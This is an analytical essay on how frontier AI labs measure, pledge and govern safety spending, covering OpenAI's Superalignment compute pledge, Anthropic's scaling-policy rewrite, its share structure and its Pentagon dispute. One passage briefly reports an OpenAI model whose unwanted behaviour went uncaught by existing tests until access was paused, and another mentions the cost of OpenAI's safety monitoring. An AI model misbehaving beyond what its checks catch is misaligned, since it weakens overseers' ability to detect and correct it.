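| Alignment and interpretability research with no commercial use | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities, and monitoring | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Security | 5 | 5 | 2 |
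| Training from human feedback | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Everything else | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 6 |

The lab could report that safety takes 20% of its spending and a critic could say 6%, and both would be honest. The 14-point difference would be about $1.4 billion at the scale of Anthropic's research and development spending in the first half of 2026.

### Counting staff, compute, money and publications

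The share also depends on whether one counts staff, compute or money. A hypothetical lab might have 1,000 researchers who cost $1 million each and use $6 billion of compute in total. If a tenth of them work on safety but get only 2% of the compute, safety is 10% of the research staff, 2% of the compute and about 3% of the money ($220 million out of $7 billion).

The most recent staff estimate is from Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), which calls the estimate rough and compares the labs' investment in safety jobs to a rounding error. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous digest of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The digest says OpenAI reportedly had about 200 safety staff and xAI two or three, but gives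 no figure for Anthropic or DeepMind.

The 3.4% figure is weak evidence. Mentat says that Olson's counting method is undisclosed, and it is unclear whether the safety staff include people who work on policy or remove abusive content. The figure is also a share of the whole workforce, so a lab that hires 500 salespeople lowers its safety share even if every safety researcher stays.

Researchers can also estimate staff numbers from job advertisements, which are easy to collect. But Epoch AI warns that advertisements show the roles a company wants to fill, not the people it employs, and that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Another method is to read a lab's published safety agenda and guess how many people it would take to carry it out, but this misses anyone who works on safety only part of the time.

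Compute is a better measure of how much a lab lets its safety researchers do, because large experiments require chips. The only compute figures are for OpenAI. One covers a single team in 2023 and 2024, and the other covers monitoring in 2026.

OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring costs about 20% of the inference compute that it covers. Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. To turn this into a share of all OpenAI's compute, one would need to know *m*, the fraction of that compute which goes to monitored inference:

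monitoring as a share of all compute = 0.2 × *m*

Monitoring takes 2% of OpenAI's compute if *m* is 10%, and 8% if *m* is 40%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the fraction. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) stresses that the overhead isn't 20% of all internal inference but calls it a substantial "compute tax". According to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but Altman gave no number.

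None of the three labs offers a usable figure for safety spending, which would be the most natural measure. Reports on Anthropic's S-1 combine safety with other research, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, does not list DeepMind's costs separately in its accounts.

Spending figures would also leave out some of the cost of being careful. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI probably used between $4 million and $15 million of compute to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Greg Brockman expected OpenAI to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, a rate of $15 million in less than three hours. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it put its largest planned run on hold. Those delays may well have cost more than the investigation, but they would not appear in the company's accounts as safety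 spending.

Publications are the easiest thing to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, by Lennart Finke, estimates how the safety share of the three labs' research output changed over time. Finke collected research posts and papers from the labs' websites and had Google's Gemini model judge from each title whether the work was about safety.

| Lab | Publications counted | Period | Trend in safety share |
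|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 86 blog posts | 2021 to 2025 | Falling |
| OpenAI | 59 blog posts | 2016 to 2025 | Rising |
| Google DeepMind | 233 papers | From 2023 | Rising slightly |

Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its output from around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent publications might rank it level with OpenAI. But a reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment website, which Finke had not searched. The apparent decline in Anthropic's safety output could therefore be partly or wholly a result of these missing posts. The estimates for the three labs were also so uncertain that their ranges overlapped or nearly did.

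A more basic problem is that labs seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable, because rivals would use it. A lab that devoted 95% of its effort to such work and published only its safety papers would score 100% on this measure. DeepMind scores lower than it should because it also publishes much science that has little to do with its Gemini models. Finke acknowledged that the count might have little connection with the labs' real priorities. It may be more useful as a measure of what outsiders see, and therefore of how a lab gains a reputation for safety.

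### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI is the only one of the three labs known to have promised safety research a fixed share of its compute. In July 2023 it gave its new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, four years to learn how to control superintelligent AI. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The announcement invited machine learning experts to apply for jobs, so the promise was also a recruiting tool.

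OpenAI's 20% pledge applied only to compute it had secured by July 2023, and the company could spread that share over four years. This was much less than a fifth of all its compute, which is what many people took the pledge to mean. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units and so had promised 20. If it used 25 units in the first year and tripled its use every year after that, it would use 1,000 units over the four years, and the promised 20 would be 2% of the total. That growth rate is realistic, since OpenAI expected its compute spending to triple in 2026.

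OpenAI did not set a schedule for providing the computing power either. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team, who said its members never learned whether to expect equal amounts each year or very little until the last year.

Half a dozen such people told Kahn that the team never got close to 20%. Its compute came out of a budget that OpenAI revised every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between revisions. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's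 oldest hardware.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about the reason. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence at the company. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. That would be worse for OpenAI, because the boardroom fight could not then have caused the shortage.

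After Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded their team. That summer, U.S. senators asked the company whether it would honour its promise to devote 20% of its compute to safety and, if not, what share went to safety research. NDTV reports that OpenAI said it would keep its promise. Altman added that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company".

Altman had a point, because the original announcement said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute to controlling superintelligent AI. But OpenAI had described its safety work on existing products such as ChatGPT as additional to this effort. If the company now counts that work too, it could meet the target partly by relabelling existing work.

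OpenAI has until July 2027, so nobody can yet show that it has broken the literal promise. It could have used a share of 1% or 2% in the first year and still increase it greatly later. Waiting might even make sense, since chips improve and later models could be better subjects for the research, but that doesn't explain very well why managers kept turning down requests from the team they had called their main research bet. OpenAI also hasn't published how much compute it had secured in July 2023 or how much of the 20% it has used, so even after the deadline, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it kept its promise.

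OpenAI could have made a better promise by committing to an amount of compute for each year, specifying which work counted, and letting an auditor check the total. Instead, it benefited from the announcement immediately and kept nearly complete freedom over when and how to fulfill the promise.

### Why money given for safety may buy something else

Because money is fungible, the effect of a gift restricted to safety depends on how the lab sets its budget. For example, a lab might spend $10 million of its $100 million budget on safety and then receive a $10 million gift restricted to safety. If its managers still want safety to take 10% of the total, they will spend $11 million of the new $110 million budget on it.

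The donor's $10 million all goes to safety, as agreed. But the lab has cut its own safety spending from $10 million to $1 million, which leaves it $9 million more for everything else. Total safety spending has therefore risen by only $1 million.

A larger gift would leave the lab less room to do this. If the donor gives $30 million, the lab must spend at least $30 million on safety, which is more than 10% of its new total of $130 million. Even if it moves all $10 million of its own safety money elsewhere, safety spending rises by $20 million. In general, if the lab has a budget of *B* and wants to spend a fraction *s* of its total on safety, a restricted gift forces it to spend more than it wants only when the gift is larger than

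*s* × *B* / (1 − *s*)

If a lab has a budget of $100 million before receiving a gift and wants to spend 10% of its total budget, including the gift, on safety, a gift restricted to safety work has the same effect as an unrestricted one unless it exceeds about $11.1 million. For a lab the size of Anthropic, with a hypothetical research budget of $20 billion and a 5% target, the threshold would be about $1.05 billion.

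Managers don't always hold safety spending to a fixed percentage. A lab might hire people for a donor's project without changing the budgets of its other safety teams, in which case safety spending would rise by the full amount of the gift. A gift could also make safety research more prestigious inside the lab and raise its share of spending. A donor who wants evidence of either effect can ask for the lab's total safety spending before and after the gift.

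Most of Anthropic's investors bought shares without requiring the company to spend any of the money on safety. If Anthropic spends 5% of each extra dollar on safety work, a $100 million investment adds $5 million to that work, whatever the investor intended. The other $95 million pays for everything else, including larger models.

### Whether building frontier models is part of safety research

Anthropic would object to that calculation, because it believes that useful safety research depends on frontier models. The argument has three steps:

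- Some dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models.
- Researchers can't study that behaviour properly without access to such a model.
- A lab that wants to prevent harm therefore has to build frontier models, so part of what it spends on them is safety spending.

There is good evidence for the first step. OpenAI built a general-purpose model that could work on its own for very long periods, and it disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. When staff began using the model, they saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. Researchers could hardly have found these problems in a weaker model that gave up after a few minutes, because the persistence that made this model useful also gave it more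 chances to misbehave.

Other studies don't need a frontier model. The researchers who developed training from human feedback in 2017 worked with simulated robots and Atari games, and people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. Their method became one of the most widely used in the field. The Superalignment team's work on weak models supervising strong ones is an intermediate case, because it needs a gap in ability between two models, but the stronger one doesn't have to be the best in the world.

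Critics object that this argument could justify any amount of spending. A larger model will always have some behaviour that a smaller one lacks, so there will always be a safety reason to build the next one. Something like this happened at OpenAI. After the backflip experiment, Amodei wanted to try human feedback on language models, but GPT-1 was too limited to hold a useful conversation. He and the researcher behind GPT-1 trained larger models, which became GPT-2, and he later led the work on GPT-3. That work made human feedback far more useful and also helped start the race that many safety researchers fear.

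It is fairer to count as safety spending only what a lab would not have spent anyway, because counting the whole cost of every frontier model would give a lab with no interest in safety almost the same safety share as Anthropic. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion training a model and its safety researchers use another $20 million of compute to study it. The research cost $20 million if the lab would have trained the model for its customers regardless, but $1.02 billion if it trained the model only for the researchers and never sold it.

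Anthropic's recent models are much closer to the first case, because the company needs them to keep its customers. It could reasonably count as safety spending the chips its safety teams use and any extra training it does for their experiments. It would struggle to justify counting much of the roughly $800 billion in compute commitments that Mowshowitz found in its S-1.

The need for access to frontier models is also a weaker argument for building them than it seems, because researchers can study a dangerous model without working for the company that made it. For example, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that don't train frontier models, to assess how its models behaved in the Hugging Face attack. Outside researchers do need the company's permission, though, and Anthropic can reasonably argue that it would be unwise to rely on less careful rivals for access.

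Working inside a frontier lab doesn't guarantee safety researchers access to its chips. By most accounts, OpenAI's Superalignment team repeatedly asked for more compute during its short existence. Anthropic's argument therefore also depends on the lab letting its safety researchers use what it builds. The best evidence of that would be the share of compute they get, which Anthropic hasn't published.

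### What people who came for safety work on

A lab's safety reputation could also attract people who then do little safety work. There are no reliable figures on how often this happens. The only evidence comes from individual careers, which include moves both into and out of safety work.

Several of Anthropic's founders had moved from safety work towards capabilities work before they started the company. Amodei ran AI safety projects at OpenAI before he led the work on GPT-3. Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, the first two names on the GPT-3 paper, also became co-founders, and Brown had also worked on the 2017 human feedback study. These founders thought they were probably still serving the same goal, since they expected someone to build such models and wanted careful people to build them first.

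Sutskever had built his reputation on making AI systems more capable, but in 2023 he made the control of superintelligent AI his main research. The Superalignment team also took in researchers from other parts of OpenAI, and in its announcement it sought machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment.

When OpenAI disbanded that team, it reassigned about 25 people. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that they moved into the company's broader research arm. This may have helped some of them, because safety researchers who sit with the people training a model can catch problems earlier. But Holmes also thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. The change also made safety staff harder to count, because a headcount can't show how much safety work a lab is doing when researchers divide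 their week between making a model honest and making it better at coding.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the danger of AI, had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model gains much of its general ability by learning from enormous amounts of text and other data. Newton doesn't suggest that Anthropic hired Coxon for safety reasons. But his career shows that a researcher can be deeply worried about AI while working on capabilities, so a lab full of worried people isn't necessarily doing much safety research.

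Even if every safety-motivated recruit joined a safety team, some would have done similar work elsewhere. Suppose a lab's reputation attracts 100 such people. Twenty join its safety teams, but 15 of them would otherwise have done safety research at a university or another lab. The other 80 work on capabilities, and 50 of those would have done capabilities work for a rival. The reputation then adds five people to safety research and 30 to capabilities research, and moves 65 between employers. These numbers are invented, and different ones could make the reputation look much better. Someone who moves from a university to a frontier lab might also do far more useful safety research there.

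A proper study would start with everyone who joined a lab from a safety job or gave safety as a reason for joining, and record which team each person was on two years later. Outsiders can't do this well from public profiles, because labs often use vague titles such as "member of technical staff". A lab could do it quickly from its personnel records. The study would also have to count people who left. Otherwise, a lab whose unhappy safety researchers had all resigned would appear to have kept everyone on safety work.

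## Whether the reputation constrains the lab

Researchers who joined Anthropic because they thought it was careful can resign or protest if it becomes less so. Investors who backed it for the same reason can refuse to invest more. If the company still needs these people, it can't easily break the promises that attracted them, so its safety reputation limits what its leaders can do.

The opposing view is that a lab needs the reputation mainly at the start and can do without it afterwards. On this view, later recruits come for the pay and shares, later investors for the growth, and few of them mind when the lab drops a promise it made to earlier ones. Both views predict that Anthropic will keep promises that require little sacrifice, so only promises that require a large one can distinguish between the views.

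The threat of resignation has clearly weakened in one respect. Twenty people would have been 40% of Anthropic's staff in 2022, when it had 50 employees, but would be about 0.4% today. Losing them could still do serious damage if they all came from a team of 40 that trained the company's best models.

Employees don't always use their leverage to promote caution, either. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about AI safety, so the staff weren't necessarily rejecting caution. But they defeated a board that had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive.

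### The belief that Anthropic would not advance the frontier

Dustin Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's first investors, reportedly believed that the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier of AI. Gwern Branwen, a writer who follows AI closely, got a similar impression from discussing the subject with Dario Amodei in late October 2022. As Branwen understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier to use in safety research, but release only its second-best ones and wait for a rival to go first. One critic of the company reports that Nishad Singh, the FTX engineer who invested in the Series B, believed much the same.

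Such a policy would have eased the worry that a careful lab speeds up the race, because rivals have much less reason to hurry when a competitor only matches what is already available than when it sells something better. Anthropic's early conduct fitted the policy. It held back its first Claude model, and Claude 2 was considerably weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. But in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier, and it has kept releasing frontier models since.

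Some Anthropic employees have said that the company never made an explicit commitment and only had priorities at the time. Anthropic's public position in March 2023 was ambiguous. The company promised to make "every effort" to keep safety research from speeding up the release of dangerous technology, but added that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

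One listener could easily have mistaken a current plan for a promise, but three people are less likely to have done so without some encouragement. All the accounts are informal, though, and Singh's is second-hand.

Whatever Amodei said, the people who relied on it couldn't enforce it. They had no contract, and by 2024 Anthropic could raise billions of dollars from Amazon and Google. The staff don't seem to have enforced it either. A critic who brought up Moskovitz's belief with several employees at a social event recalled that they found the matter odd and then moved on.

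Anthropic could defend its decision not to hold back its best models. Its rivals were already racing after ChatGPT, so holding back would have slowed them less than it might have in 2022. But that was also a reason to tell the people who had been counting on the old plan that it had changed, and some of them reportedly think Amodei broke his word.

### Rewriting the Responsible Scaling Policy

The original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 was at least in writing. It sorted models by how dangerous they could be and required certain safeguards at each level. Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became more dangerous before the safeguards were ready. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, employees told one longtime critic more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had sailors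 tie him to the mast of his ship so that he couldn't follow the sirens' song to his death.

People who took Anthropic's safety policy seriously expected the company to pause if its safety work fell behind, even if its rivals kept going. The February 2026 rewrite of the policy ended that expectation, because Anthropic no longer thinks careful developers should pause while others go ahead.

That position is reasonable, but Anthropic could have taken it in 2023, when OpenAI was already a powerful competitor. Perhaps Anthropic expected governments or other labs to adopt similar rules and later gave up waiting. Even so, outsiders learned that the promise to pause depended on what Anthropic thought its rivals would do.

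Anthropic could always rewrite its policy, so the comparison with Ulysses, who couldn't untie himself, was misleading from the start. This also weakens the threat of resignation. An employee who joined in 2021 wrote in an online discussion that a severe or willful violation of the policy would be a reason to quit, but a company that changes its policy before acting hasn't violated it. Another participant asked what could possibly count as a violation if the 2026 rewrite didn't.

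Employees could avoid this problem by deciding in advance which conduct would make them leave, such as training a model with a specific dangerous ability before specific safeguards exist. Their employer couldn't then redefine that conduct, though it could still engage in it.

Anthropic has continued to hold models back since the rewrite. It paused new releases in late November 2026, after the largest share sale in history. That is evidence against the idea that a lab stops being careful once it has raised its money. But training can continue during a pause in releases, and this pause doesn't show that the company would accept one it hadn't chosen. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would accept evaluators embedded in the company, but would not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry did too.

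### Money from the Gulf

Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabia while seeking new investors in 2024, according to the title of a report by Rooney listed in the *‘Anthropic’ directory*. In an essay that year, Amodei argued that democracies had to set the terms on which powerful AI arrived, partly so that authoritarian governments could not overpower them. Someone who chose Anthropic for its principles could reasonably have expected it to avoid money from other authoritarian governments too.

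By 2025 Anthropic was seeking investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. In a memo that became public, Amodei acknowledged that people would accuse the company of hypocrisy. He also described the main danger, which is that an investor who might join the next round has "some soft power" even without special rights, because the company wants to stay on good terms with it. Amodei worried that Anthropic might not get the largest possible sums without making other concessions. He proposed to find out how much it could raise without them, which he thought was probably still many billions of dollars, and to "hold firm" if investors asked for more.

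MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, took part in one of Anthropic's funding rounds in 2026. The investment is consistent with the memo but not with the stricter position many people had inferred from the Saudi decision. If employees objected, they didn't stop it.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic has resisted investors' soft power. Such influence may not appear in any contract, since a company that wants to please an investor can avoid doing things the investor would dislike. An unusually friendly policy towards the Emirates would be some evidence of it, but Anthropic might have commercial reasons for such a policy.

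The listing has probably reduced this pressure. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company's reserves of about $250 billion would cover about three and a half years of payments at that rate, before counting any revenue. The payments may well rise, but for the moment Anthropic can refuse an investor more easily than it could when Amodei wrote the memo.

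### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic took a much greater risk by holding to its position in its dispute with the US government. It refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can discourage other companies from buying its products.

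Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. Anthropic says the government punished it for refusing. In August a federal district court largely agreed, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Nolan reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

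Anthropic went to court rather than give in to the federal government, even though it had raised $30 billion that same month and its listing was approaching. Few companies want a fight with the government just before they sell shares to the public. If Anthropic had dropped all the principles that hurt its business once it had money, it would probably have looked for a way to give in.

This still doesn't show that the lab's reputation forced it to refuse. Amodei and his colleagues may have thought the uses were wrong, in which case they would have refused regardless of what the staff wanted. The reputation constrained the lab only if its leaders would have signed had they not feared resignations or lost trust. The dispute would look the same from outside in either case.

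The dispute's effect on Anthropic's business is also unclear. SAN put the company's annualized revenue at $47 billion around the time it first filed for a listing, up from $10 billion a year earlier, so the dispute did not prevent very fast growth. But no figures isolate its effect on business customers or hiring.

Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May, but this is an especially poor guide to how much investors value a safety reputation, because the company also loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. The refusal probably improved its safety reputation and the looser policy probably damaged it, so the effects may have partly cancelled out if investors cared about both.

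Sales records could give a better answer. Pentagon contractors had more reason to avoid Claude than similar companies that don't work for the Pentagon. If sales to contractors doubled over the next six months while sales to the other companies tripled, Anthropic would have lost about a third of the revenue it could have expected from contractors. That comparison would miss customers who came to Anthropic because they admired its refusal, but the company could ask new customers about that.

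### What Anthropic told investors about caution

Anthropic warned in its S-1 that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay their purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts. The company would suffer this harm because it was too strict for a customer, not because it was careless. The same refusal may have improved its reputation among researchers who worry about the misuse of AI and damaged it with a defence contractor.

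Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, shows that the risk section covers many other dangers and runs to 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Anthropic disclosed that people inside the company share the fear of an existential catastrophe. It also warned that insurers might not be able to cover a serious AI accident, and Nolan counts Amodei's own reputation among the risks it listed.

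A long list of risks is weak evidence of caution. Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by shareholders who later lose money, so a lab that cared only about profit would also have reason to mention catastrophe. A clear statement of how much revenue Anthropic was prepared to give up for safety would be better evidence.

Investors may eventually find out whether Anthropic's safety reputation constrains it. SAN predicted that if OpenAI released a more powerful model first, analysts could criticize Anthropic for being too slow and too safe, even if the company believed it had made the right decision. Anthropic did not face such pressure every quarter before it listed its shares.

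### Resignations, a protest and the staff who stayed

Jacob Coxon, who gave up his unvested shares when he resigned in September 2026, warned that Anthropic was behaving recklessly by continuing to develop advanced AI. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters in San Francisco. Nolan reports that the protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction.

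The protesters were asking Anthropic to give up something close to what Mowshowitz had identified as its central business plan. Abandoning that plan would hurt Anthropic more than any plausible number of resignations by people like Coxon, at least by the company's own reckoning. The protest didn't noticeably frighten investors either, and the shares closed the next day at $88.91, about 7% above the offer price.

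Some well-known safety researchers had already broken with the company. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Most of Anthropic's first employees came from that community, so such a break could have crippled the company in 2021, but today it can recruit from a much larger group.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to show that a lab could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that labs would compete on safety. "We remain true to our vision," the spokesperson said.

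Staff who stayed can make a stronger case than a spokesperson, because they know more than the critics and have had the chance to leave. The employee who joined in 2021 described the company as an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well, and thought that critics had many facts wrong and that commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. The employee had also written down conditions for resigning, including the abolition of the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement, and had resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay.

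Nolan spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. It is hard to know how many employees agree, because people who leave are more likely than average to be critical and people who stay are more likely to approve.

Resignations can also make a lab less careful by removing the people most likely to object. Suppose that 30 of 100 safety researchers think their employer is reckless. If 20 of them resign, the proportion of critics falls from 30% to 12.5% (10 of the remaining 80). The departures may embarrass the company for a few weeks, but its managers will face less internal opposition afterward. A threat to resign can therefore be more useful than an actual resignation, provided that management believes it.

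### Who can enforce the mission now

Anthropic changed its share structure when it listed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote |
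| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |

The single Class F share gives the founders a majority of the general vote, which elects the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more stock can't dilute that majority. The company wanted to protect its leaders from outside shareholders, according to two people cited in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Investors who care only about profit therefore wouldn't gain control by replacing investors who care about safety. They can still sell their shares, which would make later fundraising harder and lower the value of the staff's shares.

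The structure protects the founders' judgement, whether or not that judgement is cautious. Four of the seven can decide how to cast the Class F votes. If the seven can't form a majority, the votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The Class F share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so if only three were left, two people could still control the general vote. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the group includes both Amodeis but not Ben Mann, even though Anthropic says it is "still fair" to call him a co-founder.

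The Long-Term Benefit Trust nominally has a narrow board majority. One of its four seats was vacant in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trustees and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie, according to loops. Zinner notes that one of the trust's seats also needs additional approval after the listing. The trustees can outvote the founders' side only if they fill all four seats and their directors vote together.

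The trustees also can't stop a model's release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the S-1 gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a planned release was dangerous, they would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule or replace the chief executive. Anthropic could release the model long before that happened. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement that the company refer such decisions to its board.

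Much therefore depends on who the trustees are. Frazier called this "a gamble of sorts" on their character. They choose their own successors and can renew their one-year terms without limit. In October the four were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thought they looked like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. They may be better at noticing a conflict of interest than at judging whether a model is hiding its abilities, though they can take expert advice.

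OpenAI has a weaker safety reputation but a clearer rule for stopping a release, and outsiders know who has the power to do it. Its nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. But in ordinary cases, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee may therefore never use its power.

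Anthropic's employees also have a formal role. Before the listing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described plans to let them cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Anthropic's S-1 says their Class E shares carry votes "only on certain limited matters", and employees can't use them to order a pause or reject a military contract. But Mowshowitz found that the founders need the employees' support to overrule the trust, so staff who joined because they care about safety could protect the trust by voting against the founders.

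That veto is the closest thing to a formal link between the people the reputation attracted and the company's conduct. Its strength depends on who works at Anthropic when the vote happens. An employee who resigns in protest presumably gives up the vote, and the company will probably fill the job with someone who joined after the shares became valuable.

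## Wealth that flows back to safety funding

Most people who own Anthropic shares have little say over the company, but they can sell the shares and give the money away. So an investment in a lab can pay for safety work even if the lab spends none of it on safety, if the investor donates the profit to safety researchers outside the lab.

By late November 2026, Anthropic, its founders and its employees had set aside or promised shares worth about $248 billion at the listing price. Little of that had reached a working charity, and none of the published commitments reserves any of it for AI safety.

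### Investing in AI to pay for safety

Jaan Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He believes AI founders would find the money anyway, and he gave two other reasons in an online discussion. He donates more when he is richer, and he thinks the world needs his donations more if AI advances quickly. AI shares should do well in that case, so they work a little like insurance.

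Suppose a donor puts $10 million into AI shares that will be worth $500 million if AI advances quickly and $5 million if it stalls. In the fast case the donor has fifty times as much to give, but researchers who get money early have more time to use it. Waiting is better in the fast case only if a dollar given later does more than a fiftieth as much good as a dollar given now.

Anthropic shares bought at the price FTX paid in 2021 had risen roughly 160-fold by the listing. Donating the money in 2021 instead of investing it would have been better only if one dollar then did more good than $160 will from now on. But nobody could have counted on such a rise in 2021, and a donor who had invested in a start-up that failed would have had nothing to give.

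The policy looks best if another investor would have taken Tallinn's place, because that investor would have been less likely to spend the profits on safety. If no one would have, his donations have to make up for any harm he did by speeding Anthropic up. Tallinn agreed that it was an open question whether the safety work he paid for had compensated for the labs' progress. He called the general problem "sign uncertainty", meaning that a donor can't tell whether the net effect is good or bad, and said it often comes up when his grant advisers meet.

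Tallinn also had trouble turning shares into cash. When asked why his advisers couldn't make all the grants they wanted, he blamed illiquid assets and cryptocurrency prices, and added that about half of his giving didn't appear on the list in question. The share listing should make it easier for him to sell. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) credits Anthropic with making him a billionaire.

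### Money given, committed and promised

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It has directed more than $8 billion to charitable causes since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Most of that went to causes other than AI. The only available breakdown comes from Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site whose figures are rough and somewhat old. It puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $336 million out of $4 billion, or about 8%.

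The same site credits Tallinn with more than $150 million in total donations, including at least $51 million in 2024. He makes many of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which expected to distribute $34.92 million in its 2025 round, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). About 86% of that round was for AI safety, by Longterm Wiki's count.

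These grants show that both donors follow through, but probably little of the money came from Anthropic. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, and Tallinn's remark about cryptocurrency suggests that he was relying on other assets too.

Moskovitz and Tuna have done more than promise to give away their Anthropic shares. A spokesperson told the New York Times that they transferred the whole stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. They can't simply take it back, but they haven't named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check how much of the money will go to AI safety.

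Anthropic's own gift is less final. According to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026), Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a new Public Benefit Fund. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that it chose this form over a charity to keep its options open between different kinds of giving. That may be sensible, but it means Anthropic still controls the shares, and it has announced no timetable for spending them.

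About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares under a donation program. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for each pledged by newer staff. Many donors use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which they recommend grants. They can't take the money back, but they don't have to recommend a grant in any given year.

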